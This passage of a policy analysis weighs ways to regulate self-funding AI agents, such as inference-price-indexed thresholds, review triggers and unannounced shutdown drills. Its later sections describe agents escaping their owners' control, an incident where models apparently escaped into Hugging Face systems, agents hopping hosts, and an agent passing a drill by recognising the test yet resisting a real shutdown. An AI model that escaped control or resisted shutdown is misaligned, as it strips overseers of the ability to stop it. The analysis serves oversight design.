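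Finally, the index needs a rule for retiring benchmarks. A benchmark stops being useful when the cheapest models on sale easily pass it, or when its questions have leaked into training data. The publisher could link an old benchmark to a new one by measuring both in the same quarter, ignoring the difference in price between them, and from then on applying only the percentage changes in the new benchmark's price. Otherwise, if a question costs 1 cent on the old benchmark and 50 cents on the new one, the switch would raise the index 50-fold.

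*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of models together. This puts both on one scale, even if no model has taken every test. A legislature could fix a required level of ability on that scale, and the publisher could still replace the tests. However, a small change in the estimates could move a cheap model above the required level and suddenly lower the price of reaching it. The publisher would need to report that uncertainty, and perhaps require a model to stay above the level for several months before counting it.

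### Notice, lobbying and avoidance

People need to know in advance what a criminal law forbids, and a threshold that changes every quarter makes this harder. An agent that earns a steady $300 a month could be below the threshold in January and above it by the end of the year, even if its owner changes nothing.

A legislature could publish a schedule of thresholds instead of waiting for each new price. If the schedule assumed that inference prices would fall 47% a quarter, the $900 threshold would drop to about $560, $380, $290 and $240 over four quarters. Owners would know every figure a year ahead. But if prices fell only 32% a quarter, the reference agent would still cost $333 at the end of the year, and the $240 threshold would cover agents that lose money. The law could reduce this risk by fixing the next quarter's threshold and allowing corrections to later ones.

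Prosecuting an owner whose agent crossed the threshold because other companies cut their prices would be harsh. A duty to register the agent and name a person responsible for it, with a few weeks to comply, would be much easier to defend. The law could reserve criminal penalties for people who knowingly hide an agent or ignore an order to stop it.

Frequent revision also gives affected companies more chances to influence the threshold. California's experience suggests they can weaken a law before it takes effect. KQED reports that legislators softened SB 53 to overcome industry pushback. An automatic formula leaves fewer decisions to lobby over each year, but it gives companies more reason to influence the original choice of reference agent and price data. Most revisions would lower the threshold and cover more agents, so the agents' owners would benefit from any delay.

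Owners could also arrange their accounts to stay under the threshold. Bank customers have long split large cash transactions to avoid having them reported. In 1987, the Treasury required banks to combine related transactions, and banks must also report suspicious attempts to split them. GAO found that banks sometimes struggled to tell which transactions to combine. Some police agencies complained that large combined reports about unrelated people were useless to them.

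An agent's owner could likewise split its income among copies, but a well-designed index would make this less attractive than a fixed sum does. Suppose an agent earns $1,000 a month and both its running cost and the threshold are $236. The owner would need five copies earning $200 each to keep every copy below the threshold. They would cost $1,180 to run, so the owner would lose $180 a month.

This protection works only if the agent costs about as much to run as the reference agent. An agent that runs for $100 a month could still split its income among copies that receive $200 each, and make money on every copy. The reference agent would therefore have to be close to the cheapest that can do the work, and choosing it would again require finding out what owners have built.

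### A ratio without a sum

A legislature could write the law to cover any agent whose income exceeds its running cost, instead of setting a sum that has to be updated. This test would never need recalibrating, and nobody would have to publish an estimate of what a typical agent costs to run.

However, this does poorly on California's three practical questions. Owners cannot know before releasing an agent whether customers will pay enough to cover its costs. Calculating the ratio requires rules for how to count subscriptions, shared servers and payments to the owner. Outsiders may be able to see income arriving in a public cryptocurrency wallet, but not what the agent spends on a private server.

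A minimum income could exclude trivial programs. But if the minimum is meant to exclude weak agents, it too will need adjusting as inference costs fall. A minimum meant only to spare regulators from dealing with tiny sums could stay fixed for longer, because that purpose does not depend on what an agent costs to run.

### A review triggered by price changes

A legislature could also order a review whenever costs change by a set amount, rather than on a fixed schedule. California's two reviews in 2026 differed in a similar way. The law set a deadline for the annual review, while the governor's review responded to particular incidents and finished within about two months.

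The choice of trigger would greatly affect the number of reviews. If the law required a review each time the price of inference halved, a price decline of 47% a quarter would trigger one about every 3.3 months, or ten in three years. If the law instead required a review each time the $900 agent's running cost halved, the first would come after 4.6 months, at $450, and the second after 13 months, at $225. There would be no third review, because the agent's costs other than inference stay at $180.

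| Trigger | Reviews in three years, inference falling 47% a quarter | Reviews in three years, inference falling 32% a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Price of inference halves | 10 | 6 |
| Running cost halves | 2 | 2 |

The second trigger concentrates reviews in the period when the threshold changes most and avoids reviews of price cuts that hardly affect an agent's total bill. But it depends on the same cost data as an index, and it would miss changes in what solvent agents can do.

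A review also takes time. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the general dilemma that rules adopted too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting for evidence may leave serious risks uncovered. A trigger would at least ensure that somebody looked at the evidence. To stop the review from being ignored, the law could apply the new index figure automatically unless the legislature chose another within, say, 60 days.

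### Whether an accountable person can stop the agent

The third alternative would replace any financial test with a test of whether an identifiable person who is legally responsible for the agent can stop it and all its copies. This directly addresses the concern that a solvent agent could keep running after its owner loses interest in it.

There are partial precedents. California's SB 53 includes a model evading its developer's or user's control among the possible sources of catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). During the bill's passage, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed that developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control. The governor's November recommendations go further by calling for verified shutdown procedures and a state power to order their use.

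The next table applies an indexed sum, a ratio and this control test to four systems. The indexed threshold is $236 a month.

| System | Indexed sum | Ratio above 1 | Nobody accountable can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's agent that earns $1,000, costs $236 and has a working off switch | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| An abandoned agent that earns $300, costs $236 and moves between hosts | Covered | Covered | Covered |
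| A web page that earns $3, costs $2 and has an owner who can delete it | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| An agent on hijacked devices, with no income | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The control test separates the firm's agent from the abandoned one, which neither economic test can do. It also covers the agent on hijacked devices. Falling inference prices don't change any of the four results in the last column, unless an agent uses the savings to escape its owner's control.

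A regulator could use a shutdown drill to test whether an owner controls an agent. The owner would name the person responsible, list the agent's servers and wallets, and later receive an unannounced order to shut it down. The agent would pass if every copy stopped within a set time and none restarted. If no owner came forward, the regulator could treat the agent as uncontrolled, but would still have to find it first.

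An off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. In the Hugging Face incident, the company detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. OpenAI might have passed a shutdown drill that told staff which model to stop, even though it failed to notice that its models had escaped. A useful test would therefore also measure how quickly the responsible person detects a problem.

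Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing data on how well people can oversee AI agents and intervene in their actions, and giving outside evaluators access to check the data. This would be easier inside a laboratory than for thousands of small agents on different hosts, since the agents' owners may have neither monitoring staff nor complete records.

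An owner could also lose control after a successful drill. The owner might lose the password to a server, or the agent might gain permission to create accounts that the owner doesn't know about. The regulator would have to repeat the drill after major changes to the agent's software or permissions. An agent could also behave well during a drill and resist a real shutdown, so a pass would be weaker evidence of control if the agent can recognise the test.
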